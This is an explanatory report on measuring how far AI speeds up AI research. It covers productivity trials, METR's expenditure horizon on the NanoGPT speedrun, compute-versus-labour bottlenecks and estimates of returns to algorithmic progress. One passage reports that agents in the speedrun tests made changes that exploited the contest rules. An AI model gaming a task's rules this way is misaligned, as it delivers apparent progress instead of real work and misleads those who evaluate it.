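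The most defensible range for the uplift among technical workers in early 2026 seems to be 1.2 to 2. The lower figure comes from the returning developers in the second trial and is probably too low, while the upper figure comes from self-reports and is probably too high. Researchers at a frontier laboratory may well have exceeded this range. All these figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

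### Code counts and automation indices

Laboratories can also count what their staff produce. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the article that reports this figure, the company uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, which cannot give exactly the same ratio because output had already started to climb in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

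The count also compares two dates, so it lacks a human-only baseline. But output per engineer was flat for four years, turned upwards when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster when Claude began to work alone for longer. Hiring or better office software are unlikely to have produced that pattern. AI has clearly changed how much code Anthropic writes, but how much this helps its research is still an open question. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

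Indices of automation cover the rest of research as well as code. Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. By this index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it now had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

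These figures measure autonomy, and converting them into speed takes further assumptions. If the 26 per cent refers to work that people would otherwise have done, supervising Claude takes no time, and the staff it frees can all move to the other 74 per cent, this alone would make research about 1.35 times as fast. The gain is smaller if supervision takes up much of the time saved, and larger if Claude also helps with the work that people lead. The steep rise since February is probably better evidence than the level, though a model that rates its successors' work might change its standards.

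### The expenditure horizon

Another approach is to measure what an agent achieves alone, for the same money as a person, instead of comparing people with and without AI. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of text prediction on eight Nvidia H100 chips as fast as possible. From May 2024 to April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. In April, METR (2026) had argued that such contests are useful because the task resembles real AI research and because the long record of human progress makes it possible to estimate what that progress cost.

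In July, METR (2026) defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only on smaller budgets. Suppose a person costs $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and an agent achieves 1.2 per cent with its first $1,000 and nothing more after that. A person would need $3,000 to match the agent, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

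The $2,500 figure is METR's estimate of the human labour cost of each per cent of improvement at this stage of the speedrun. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement. They recalled spending about 24 hours on each record, or roughly 14 hours for each per cent. METR also had a Claude model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low where METR could check them against the contributors' own, and after a correction they came to about 16 hours for each per cent. At $150 an hour this makes $2,400, which METR rounded up. The early records cost only about $200 for each per cent, because contributors were mostly importing existing methods.

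METR then started agents from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds, and let them spend up to $10,000 each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 found a real improvement of about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, as much as one or two typical human contributions. Their horizons were $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the whole speedrun. It concludes that agents working alone have so far had a minimal effect on the speedrun's progress.

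The maintainer of the speedrun reviewed the two best agents' work and would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas, but only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. He called GPT-5.5's overhaul of the way data reaches the chips the "coolest one", while most of the other changes just adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. Some changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping work on part of the model once it was very close to the target.

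The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost. Its estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. It also leaves out what people spent on chips, while experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the agents' costs. Both omissions make the agents look worse than they are. But the horizons credit the agents with changes that the maintainer would reject. An agent might also have seen solutions in training, as METR discovered when it started some runs from a much older record.

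The two best models in these runs are no longer the newest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists three later models that METR did not test: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. A larger gap in the evidence is that METR measured only agents working alone, while most researchers work with AI. A person who knows when to use an agent and when to ignore it should do better than either alone, though in METR's first trial people with AI did worse than people without it.

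### The apple-picking model

If an agent finds an improvement more cheaply than a person, it might seem that running it twice would find two. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it may not. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree and the agent to a robot that picks fast but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach every branch. In their equation, the share of apples still on the tree is

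λ · e^(−*hx* − *ay*) + (1 − λ) · e^(−*hx*)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which people and agents find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

In one example, the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds them at five times the human rate (λ = 0.4, *h* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5 for each $1,000). With the first $2,000, the agent picks 25 per cent of the apples, while people would pick 18 per cent for the same money. The next $2,000 adds only 9 percentage points and the $2,000 after that only 3, because the agent keeps searching branches that it has nearly emptied. People working alone overtake it at about $4,400, which is its expenditure horizon.

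A sensible laboratory would switch to people earlier, after about $2,000, because each further dollar then buys more apples from people than from the agent. People then remove about a tenth of the remaining apples with every $1,000, the same rate as without the agent. In this model, the agent therefore brings only a one-time jump. The progress multiplier would be high just after the release of a new AI model and fall back to 1 until the next release. Since companies release models in quick succession, the jumps might look like a steady acceleration.

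The model also explains why the same kind of test can make agents look superhuman or nearly useless. Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's test code 52 times as fast, while Opus 4.8 improved the speedrun by 1.5 per cent. The two are different models, but the gap is probably due more to the hundreds of hours of skilled work, some of it with AI help, that had already found the speedrun's easier improvements. A project by Andrej Karpathy had a result in between. His agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small model over two days, kept about 20, and reduced the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy called the improvements real, but not novel research. Human contributors to the speedrun invented an optimiser called Muon, which by itself cut training time by 21 per cent and was later used in several large models.

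Cunningham and Shetty give inconsistent estimates of how much the agents of March 2026 could add before they stalled. One is a week of professional work, and the other is about a month, which they describe as a very loose reading of the evidence. They also leave out two things that would make agents more useful: AI can help people make the harder improvements, and each human discovery may create new easy ones. An agent that only does quick, well-defined work could therefore keep contributing if people kept finding new problems for it.

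Later measurements suggest that the stall is more gradual than a hard ceiling would produce. In METR's speedrun tests, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar gain, so the return on each extra dollar still fell steeply.

*Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that AI runs on, compares one long run with the best of two or four short runs that use the same total chip time. If agents ran out of ideas quickly, the long run should have little advantage. The long run did better on all six tasks for GPT-6 Astra and on three of the six for Claude Opus 5.5. So at least one current agent can build on its earlier work for longer than the simplest version of the apple-picking model would suggest, although the comparison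 doesn't include human researchers.

More chip time doesn't make up for a weaker agent, however. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a language model, with up to 1,000 hours of chip time. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76 per cent of the gap to a model NVIDIA had trained itself. Across the ten agents, chip time had no clear relation to how highly people rated the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000.

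The reach of agents probably also differs between parts of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well where trials are quick and cheap, as with prompts and the software around a model. They expect agents to do less well in the main stage of training, where an idea that works at small scale may fail at large scale and testing it there is expensive.

### When nobody works without AI any more

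The human-only baseline gets harder to observe as AI gets better. In early 2025, METR could still find developers willing to do half their tasks without AI, but by the end of that year many refused. Trials also sacrifice more productivity as the speed-up grows, because developers must do half the work without AI. Surveys depend on respondents remembering how they worked before AI. METR's respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, and in a few years many researchers will have no memory of working without it.

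The baseline also changes. If a laboratory took AI away from its staff tomorrow, they would face a lot of code they had not written and may not fully understand, and they would be used to working with an agent. They would probably do worse than a team that had never had AI. A trial in which people complied could therefore overstate the uplift, whereas METR's second trial understated it because people avoided working without AI.

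METR has proposed several fixes. It could run shorter, more intense experiments at higher pay, or give all developers the same fixed tasks so that nobody can hold any back. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop them from choosing between tasks but make them harder to recruit. An experiment with fixed tasks would measure how much time AI saves on a given list, but not what people would choose to do with that time.

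Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics. One is a trial comparing three kinds of team: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI under agreed rules. If mixed teams clearly beat AI alone, people are still contributing; otherwise, the work is close to automatable. They warn that the result will depend on the participants' skill, and that human performance is hard to reproduce from year to year, so a trend might reflect changes in who took part.

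Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, built a new human baseline for one part of research, judging which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The 24 experts they recruited had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts and the AI models proposed experiments for eight new research tasks, and the same Claude agent carried them out for everyone, on a single chip with a budget of 40 hours. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute to match the best expert on each task, or about 17 hours where the expert took 40. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

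The trend in these results depends on the measure. By compute needed, the advantage of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling only every 14 months before. By final score, regardless of compute, Jaffe and Sherburn find no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. Both can be true when scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the expert's final score much sooner and needs much less compute. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, where AI is likely to do best. Their human baseline already includes an AI that writes all the code, so the comparison can measure the effect of better judgement but not the whole effect of AI.

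Other metrics listed by Chan and colleagues need no human-only baseline. A company could report how many researchers it employs, how they divide their time, how it divides its compute, and what share of its R&D spending goes on compute instead of people. A rising compute share may mean that AI is replacing labour, but buying more chips for training would also raise it, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. Because much of this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies could give some of it to governments or auditors in confidence.

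Cunningham and colleagues would most like laboratories to publish how much progress each dollar buys on real training problems when spent on agents, on people, or on both together. That would extend METR's expenditure horizon to the most important case, people working with AI. They would also like a trial comparing how much researchers get done with a better model and a worse one. Participants would not have to give up AI, so the trial would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second one. A series of such comparisons, from one model to the next, could substitute for the missing human-only baseline, but it would have to start soon, while some people can still tell how much the first model helps.

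METR has also suggested attaching real consequences to its survey questions. It asked people what they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29 per cent of their salary, but nobody had to pay. In a stricter version, some respondents would actually lose access for the month. METR would also ask employers, since they receive most of the value of the work, and it advises laboratories to survey managers before individual staff. A manager who had to choose between a budget for agents and a budget for new researchers would have a reason to estimate AI's value accurately.

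## Converting faster research labour into faster AI progress

If AI does some research tasks ten times faster, AI progress will speed up by much less than a factor of ten. The other tasks limit the gain in total research labour, and a shortage of chips for experiments limits what the extra labour can achieve.

### Tasks that AI does not speed up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of labour, and AI lets researchers do 80 of those hours' work ten times faster. The 80 hours become 8, the other 20 stay as they are, and the project takes 28 hours. The same people can then do about 3.6 times as much (100/28). If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so they could do at most 5 times as much. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the labour *k* times faster, total labour output rises by a factor of

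1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Under Amdahl's law, raising AI's share of the work from 80 to 90 per cent, still at ten times the speed, increases the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 5.3 times. Infinite speed on the original 80 per cent would give a speed-up of only 5 times.

The limit of 5 assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Real projects are more flexible. A laboratory with plenty of AI labour might analyse each experiment so thoroughly that its people have to choose fewer new ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a laboratory that can make trade-offs of this kind. If AI can do a share *s* of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, total labour output is at most

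(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − *q*))

times what the staff could produce alone. Here *q* measures how far extra work on one task can make up for missing work on another, from 0 (not at all) up to, but not including, 1. With *s* at 80 per cent and *q* at 0, the limit is 5, as before. With *q* at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses in his estimates, it is about 62. A laboratory would need enormous amounts of AI labour to get near that limit, however. In the same model, AI labour worth 10 times the staff's gives about 10 times the output, 100 times gives 33 and 1,000 times gives 52.

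Simpler models add up all research labour as if it were interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so in his model no amount of AI labour can do a task that is beyond the AI's ability, although it can make the task less of an obstacle.

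### Labour without more chips

Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute. A simple way to include it is to multiply labour, raised to some power, by experimental compute, raised to another. With an illustrative exponent of one third for labour, and everything measured relative to today, the formula is

research output = labour^(1/3) × experimental compute^(2/3)

If experimental compute stays the same, 3.6 times the labour gives about 1.5 times the research output, and 10 times the labour gives about 2.2 times. Getting ten times the output without more chips would take 1,000 times the labour. Multiplying labour by 1.2 to 2, the most defensible range for early 2026, would raise research output by only 6 to 26 per cent. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would raise it by about 60 per cent.

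One third is a reasonable starting point for the exponent on research labour because salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models in an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They show that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of the spending. If a company spends twice as much on chips as on people, one per cent more chips costs twice as much as one per cent more people. If the extra chips did not also bring twice the gain, the company could do better by moving money from one to the other.

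That estimate doesn't cover the whole research budget, and the rule fails if a company can't buy as many chips as it wants. Spending shares also show only the effect of small changes, so they are weak evidence about what would happen with a hundred times the labour.

Doubling research output may not double the rate of AI progress either, because teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

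### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can do so only slightly or not at all. Taxis and drivers are complements, since a firm with ten taxis can't put an eleventh on the road by hiring another driver.

Labour can replace some experimental compute if researchers choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. The TasteVal results suggest that better judgement can save compute, at least on small tasks with clear scores. The argument that labour and compute are complements is that researchers must eventually test their ideas, and some tests need a lot of compute however clever the researcher is.

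Economists cover both cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula:

*F* = (*γE*^*s* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*s*)^(1/*s*), where *s* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

In this formula, *F* is research output, *E* is experimental compute, *L* is labour and *γ* is the weight on compute, while *s* no longer means the automated share. The important number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At exactly 1 the formula turns into the simple product with fixed exponents. With *γ* at two thirds and experimental compute fixed, extra labour has these effects:

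| *σ* | 3.6 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 20 | No limit |

Except in the extreme case of fixed proportions, the value of *σ* makes little difference while labour gains are modest. With 3.6 times the labour, output is 1.3 to 1.7 times today's. With 100 times the labour, output could be 1.5 or 20 times today's, depending on *σ*. A laboratory could therefore have a steady speed-up for years without learning whether a shortage of compute was about to end it.

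### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from what AI companies buy. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training and research.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When people become more expensive relative to chips, a company should buy more compute for each employee, and the size of this response reveals *σ*:

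ln(research compute per employee) = *σ* × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ* at 2.58, meaning that each 1 per cent rise in the price of labour relative to compute went with about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. Compute and labour therefore look like strong substitutes.

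A second version replaces the amount of research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. As models grow, each such experiment needs more chips. The second estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and large experiments are almost perfect complements.

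The two versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to wages. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If calculations matter, it is buying much more of something that has become cheaper, as one would expect if compute and labour are substitutes. If large experiments matter instead, its researchers can't do without them, so it keeps paying for them even as they become more expensive.

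Whitfill and Wu consider an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips plausible if the first version is right and fairly implausible if the second is. They don't choose between the two. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

The second version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later estimate for 2024 is that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect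 the estimates, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error, but a ratio that changed over the years would distort both.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It stays between 2.3 and 2.8 when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024, use only DeepMind's data or correct for other influences on wages. But it drops to 1.49 for the years since 2020, with too much uncertainty to rule out complements, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 implies that compute and labour are complements, not substitutes. With so few observations, the study provides stronger evidence that the answer depends on which kind of experiment matters than it does for either estimate.

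### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

One objection to the compute-bottleneck argument is that algorithmic progress relieves the bottleneck. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. If it also halves the compute needed to run AI workers, the laboratory can run twice as many. Because labour and experiments then grow together, it no longer matters much whether they are complements.

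The objection would also lower the first estimate. If better algorithms made experiments cheaper, the true price of experimental compute fell faster than chip rents did. Companies then responded to a larger price change than Whitfill and Wu's main calculation assumes, so *σ* must be lower than 2.58. Compute and labour therefore look less like substitutes, although the same objection makes a bottleneck less harmful.

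In the version with large experiments, the gain in efficiency cancels out. A laboratory that can train the same model with half the compute will probably use all its compute to train a better model. Whitfill and Wu point out that a full-size test of the next idea then needs as many chips as before. If new data centres let the laboratory make its training runs four times larger, it also needs four times the experimental compute to run the same number of full-size tests.

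A laboratory short of chips could stop making its models bigger and instead train models of the same quality with less and less compute, leaving more for experiments. This would probably work for a while, but it would bring only what Ord calls an efficiency explosion, with more AI workers but not cleverer ones. The benefits might also be uneven, because a method that lets a model run on less compute doesn't necessarily let it be trained on less. The number of AI workers could then grow faster than the number of experiments the laboratory can run for them.

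Small experiments are another way around the bottleneck. If researchers can predict the results of a full training run from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. People already do this, so it will speed up progress further only if AI gets better at it than they are. The approach also requires that what works in a small model works in a large one.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

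Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important algorithmic improvements of the past decade helped large models much more than small ones. They tested the improvements to try to reproduce a widely used estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Using small language models, they removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, still smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of nearly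 300.

Gundlach and colleagues compared model designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, grew with the amount of compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Companies also learned to devote a larger share of their growing compute to training data and a smaller share to model size, which gives a further 3.7-fold gain. Including other changes, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. These two changes make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

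Suppose the saving from such a method doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that saves a factor of 5 in a small test then saves a factor of 320 in a run a million times larger. Measured efficiency would rise every year as companies built bigger models, even if nobody discovered anything after the first year. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that most of the measured progress may come from growing compute rather than a stream of new ideas.

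This would tie software gains to the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is the effective compute, *A* × *T*. In the extreme case it is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If *A* and *T* are both 100, capability is 10,000 in either model. If automated researchers then raise *A* to 1,000 with the same chips, capability rises to 100,000 in the usual model but stays at 10,000 in the extreme one.

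Limits on compute could also stop researchers from finding such methods. An idea that works well in a large training run may show little benefit in a small one, or even make the small model worse. AI workers that could run only small tests would discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for doubt, which is that laboratories may have found methods that favour large models because they were building large models. If their stock of chips were fixed, they would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. The NanoGPT speedrun gives this idea some support, since its large gains came without more chips, though partly from existing methods. A laboratory would still have to show that such gains lead to models better than today's largest.

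The historical finding has weaknesses. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. Researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap between them. Gundlach and colleagues also left out most of what has driven progress since 2023, including training models to reason. Their finding that efficiency gains have depended on scale may not apply to future gains.

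### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 people, mostly AI researchers, about automating their field. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were in academia and the rest elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

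Sixteen of the interviews touched on possible constraints. Participants named compute as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Some who mentioned compute thought more engineering and investment would solve the problem, while others saw a physical limit that might prevent explosive growth. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad, since AI can already produce any number of ideas. One frontier researcher was more optimistic and said human time would "drop out" as a constraint once models could judge their own answers.

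These counts record who raised a subject, so they don't show that the other 14 participants considered compute plentiful. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose them partly through personal contacts, and had one author devise the categories alone. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The companies' researchers know more about current systems, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. The interviews are also a year old, and AI's research judgement has improved since.

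Participants in ten interviews also mentioned that laboratories have to divide their chips between customers and their own research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If a company believed this, it could serve fewer customers to relieve a shortage of experimental compute, as long as it could do without the revenue.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to the *AI 2027* scenario, Lambert doubts that faster coding would remove the main obstacles to AI progress. He describes research as messy work that depends on examining data, building intuition and sometimes risking a large run on a hunch. He cites a small set of artificial training examples that was meant to teach a model to follow instructions but unexpectedly also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that no score would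 have led researchers to make. He also thinks laboratories are too short of compute to give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of it.

A commenter on the post who thinks a rapid explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In the scenario, AI that fully automates coding makes AI R&D only about 5 times as fast, and the commenter expects more like 3. The larger gains come from AI that outperforms people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The scenario has 200,000 copies of that AI working at 40 times human speed, equal to 8 million workers, and they make research about 25 times as fast. For a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, that would be 8,000 times the labour, which implies a labour exponent of about 0.36. Even this aggressive forecast assumes steeply diminishing returns to labour, with an exponent close to the illustrative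 one third. Lambert mainly disagrees with it about whether AI will soon be able to do all of AI research.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Because the historical data are poor, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill have argued for experiments. The most direct experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much they improve their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour at random. If extra researchers achieved little without extra chips, labour and compute would be complements.

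The teams would need very different amounts of labour. With the weights used in the table above, doubling the labour raises output by 20 per cent if *σ* is 0.5 and by 30 per cent if it is 2.58. Research results vary so much that these would be hard to tell apart in a trial. With ten times the labour, output would be 1.4 or 3.2 times as high. That difference is much easier to detect, but hardly any company would put ten times its usual staff on a project just for an experiment.

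Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which is cheaper and easier to vary. A laboratory could give two groups of agents the same number of chips for experiments but give one group ten times the inference compute, then repeat the test with more chips for both. This would measure what extra agents achieve at their present ability. The result might not hold for more capable agents, which could get more from each experiment.

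Their easiest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be guesses, and AI developers have misjudged even their own speed. But managers make this trade-off in their budgets, so they may have a better idea than most people. It would help to ask about ten times the researchers as well, because doubling is too small a change to distinguish the two cases.

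Ho and Whitfill also propose controlled training runs to find out how much of past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would consider a software-driven explosion less likely. They further propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If the methods transfer reliably, a laboratory could do most of its research on small models, and a shortage of compute would matter much less. The decisive test would be at the scale of the largest models, where a single trial can cost as much as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run it.

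## Estimating the returns to further algorithmic progress

If AI does all of a laboratory's research and the stock of chips is fixed, progress speeds up only when the growth of the AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### From Jones's equation to the threshold

Economists compare these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. For AI, with *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *L* for research labour, the equation is

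d*A*/d*t* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ describes how much faster a laboratory makes progress when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort, which pushes λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace requires four times as many researchers.

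The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate of efficiency, *g*:

*g* = θ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

If β were 0, a team of fixed size could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.5, the same team's yearly percentage gain has halved by the time efficiency has quadrupled.

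Full automation changes what *L* stands for. The number of AI workers a laboratory can run is its inference compute, *K*, divided by the compute each worker needs. If doubling efficiency halves what each worker needs, AI labour is proportional to *K* × *A*. With *K* fixed, the growth rate becomes

*g* = θ × (*K* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(−β) = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

A rise in efficiency now adds workers, which raises growth through λ, and uses up easy ideas, which lowers growth through β. The growth rate rises with efficiency exactly when λ exceeds β. Economists write the ratio λ/β as *r*, the returns to research effort, so progress speeds up only if *r* exceeds 1. This is equivalent to the earlier test for self-sustaining acceleration, because the yearly gain in efficiency varies with *A*^(1 + λ − β), and its elasticity is above 1 when λ exceeds β.

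*r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They imagine one AI researcher who writes a paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run two researchers. If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, *r* is about 0.6. The two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If every doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, *r* is about 1.7. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and all later doublings would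 also happen within eight months of the start. If the number of papers exactly doubles each time, *r* is 1 and progress is steady.

### Estimating *r* from two growth rates

There is no fully automated laboratory to observe, so economists estimate *r* from the history of human research. Suppose efficiency has grown at a constant percentage rate for years. The growth rate can stay constant only if the rise in *L*^λ has exactly offset the fall in *A*^(−β), which means that λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. It follows that

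*r* = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort every twelve, *r* is 12/8, or 1.5. For comparison, productivity in the whole US economy grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15 per cent, which puts *r* at about 0.27.

The shortcut of dividing efficiency growth by growth in research effort is unreliable when growth isn't steady. If a field stopped hiring, its efficiency would keep rising for years at a slowing rate, and dividing that rate by zero growth in effort would make the returns look infinite. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a large error of this kind for Stockfish, a free chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, the program's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, and the number of tests its developers ran, a proxy for research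 effort, grew by 23 per cent a year. The ratio gives an *r* of 2.4. But fitting Jones's equation to 255 observations of the program's strength gives an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The fitted exponents imply that Stockfish was improving faster than its growth in testing could sustain, so its efficiency growth was bound to slow.

Research effort at frontier laboratories may also have stopped growing at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues take the 100-fold rise in OpenAI's internal coding inference as a sign that effort is now growing much faster than the threefold a year they assume. If so, dividing this year's growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort would underestimate *r*, because the extra effort has had little time to raise efficiency.

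### The published estimates

For chess, Erdil and colleagues had frequent data. For four other kinds of software they knew only the average rate of improvement over the whole period, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They began with very wide assumptions about the exponents and used the one observation to narrow them. Their results are medians with 90 per cent ranges:

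| Field | *r* | 90 per cent range | Dividing the growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

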